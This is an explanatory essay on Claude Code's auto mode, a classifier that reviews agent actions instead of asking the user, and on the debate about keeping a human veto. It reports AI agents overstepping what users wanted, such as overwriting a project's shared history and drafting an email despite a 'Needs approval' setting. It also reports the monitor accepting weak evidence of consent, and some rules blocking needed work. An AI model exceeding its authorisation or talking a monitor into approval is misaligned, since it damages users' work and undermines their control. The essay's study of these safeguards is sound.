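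Claude Code's auto mode has spread beyond the subscription plans where it became the default in August. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Only some actions reach the reviewing model. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user's own "deny" and explicit "ask" rules apply first. Reading files changes nothing and edits inside the project are easy to reverse, so both go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the reviewing model. Its quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about whether the user authorised it.

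The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. But the classifier may therefore lack facts it needs, such as whether a job the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops.

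In Anthropic's tests from March, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the current miss rate may be lower.

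#### What Anthropic found in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users allowed their data to be used. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

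Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from real work, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. An engineer quoted in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because they more often involve systems where serious harm is possible.

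The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in at least 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, giving auto mode the higher rate. But auto mode sessions may contain more actions, in which case a comparison per session would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic designed the classifier, chose the measure and reported the result, so a randomized comparison by an outside group would be much stronger evidence.

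### Should the user keep the veto?

The case for replacing human approval is that it has become a formality. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command, and no permission design can protect a user who clicks "allow" regardless. Yan's results support this, because the model in the automated-review group referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, and a person approved every one that went ahead. OpenAI, which has built a similar reviewer for Codex, says that stopping for routine permissions every few minutes would make a team of agents far less useful.

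The developer Simon Willison accepts part of this argument. In March, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was unconvinced by AI-based protections against malicious instructions because these protections don't always give the same answer. He preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on file and network access. By August, he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He asked for more independent confirmation and was looking for ways to keep harmful tools and data out of agents' reach altogether.

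One objection to automated review is that it moves the user's trust to a second AI system. "It blocks 89% of dangerous commands" is a capability claim, and users may respond by giving the agent more to do. If the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment held in real work, automated review would let through 11% of dangerous actions instead of 86%, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions before users were worse off. But nobody has measured how much users expand an agent's authority when they know its actions are being checked.

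The other objection is about authority. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) argue that some permission settings create the appearance of control while reducing users' actual control. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often forced users to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking, and they could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Code's auto mode is more open, since users can see it and switch it off. Codex's reviewer is also optional. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer leaves the sandbox unchanged and replaces only the person who answers requests to go beyond it.

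Besides preventing disasters, a veto lets users control harmless actions taken on their behalf. The students who asked to see an email before it went to their professor wanted the final say over a message in their name, rather than protection from a destructive action. A classifier that looks for destructive actions wouldn't stop a polite, harmless email that the user would have worded differently.

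The two sides disagree more about who should decide on non-routine commands than about routine ones. Some customers in Vorwerck's article combine auto mode with fixed limits or human checks. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all of his coding, but the company's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and he personally checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so they may be more careful than most.

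This mixture keeps the user's authority only if the user writes the rules, and Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that postponed the decision. The firmer "never" rules in that study blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the day's work required.
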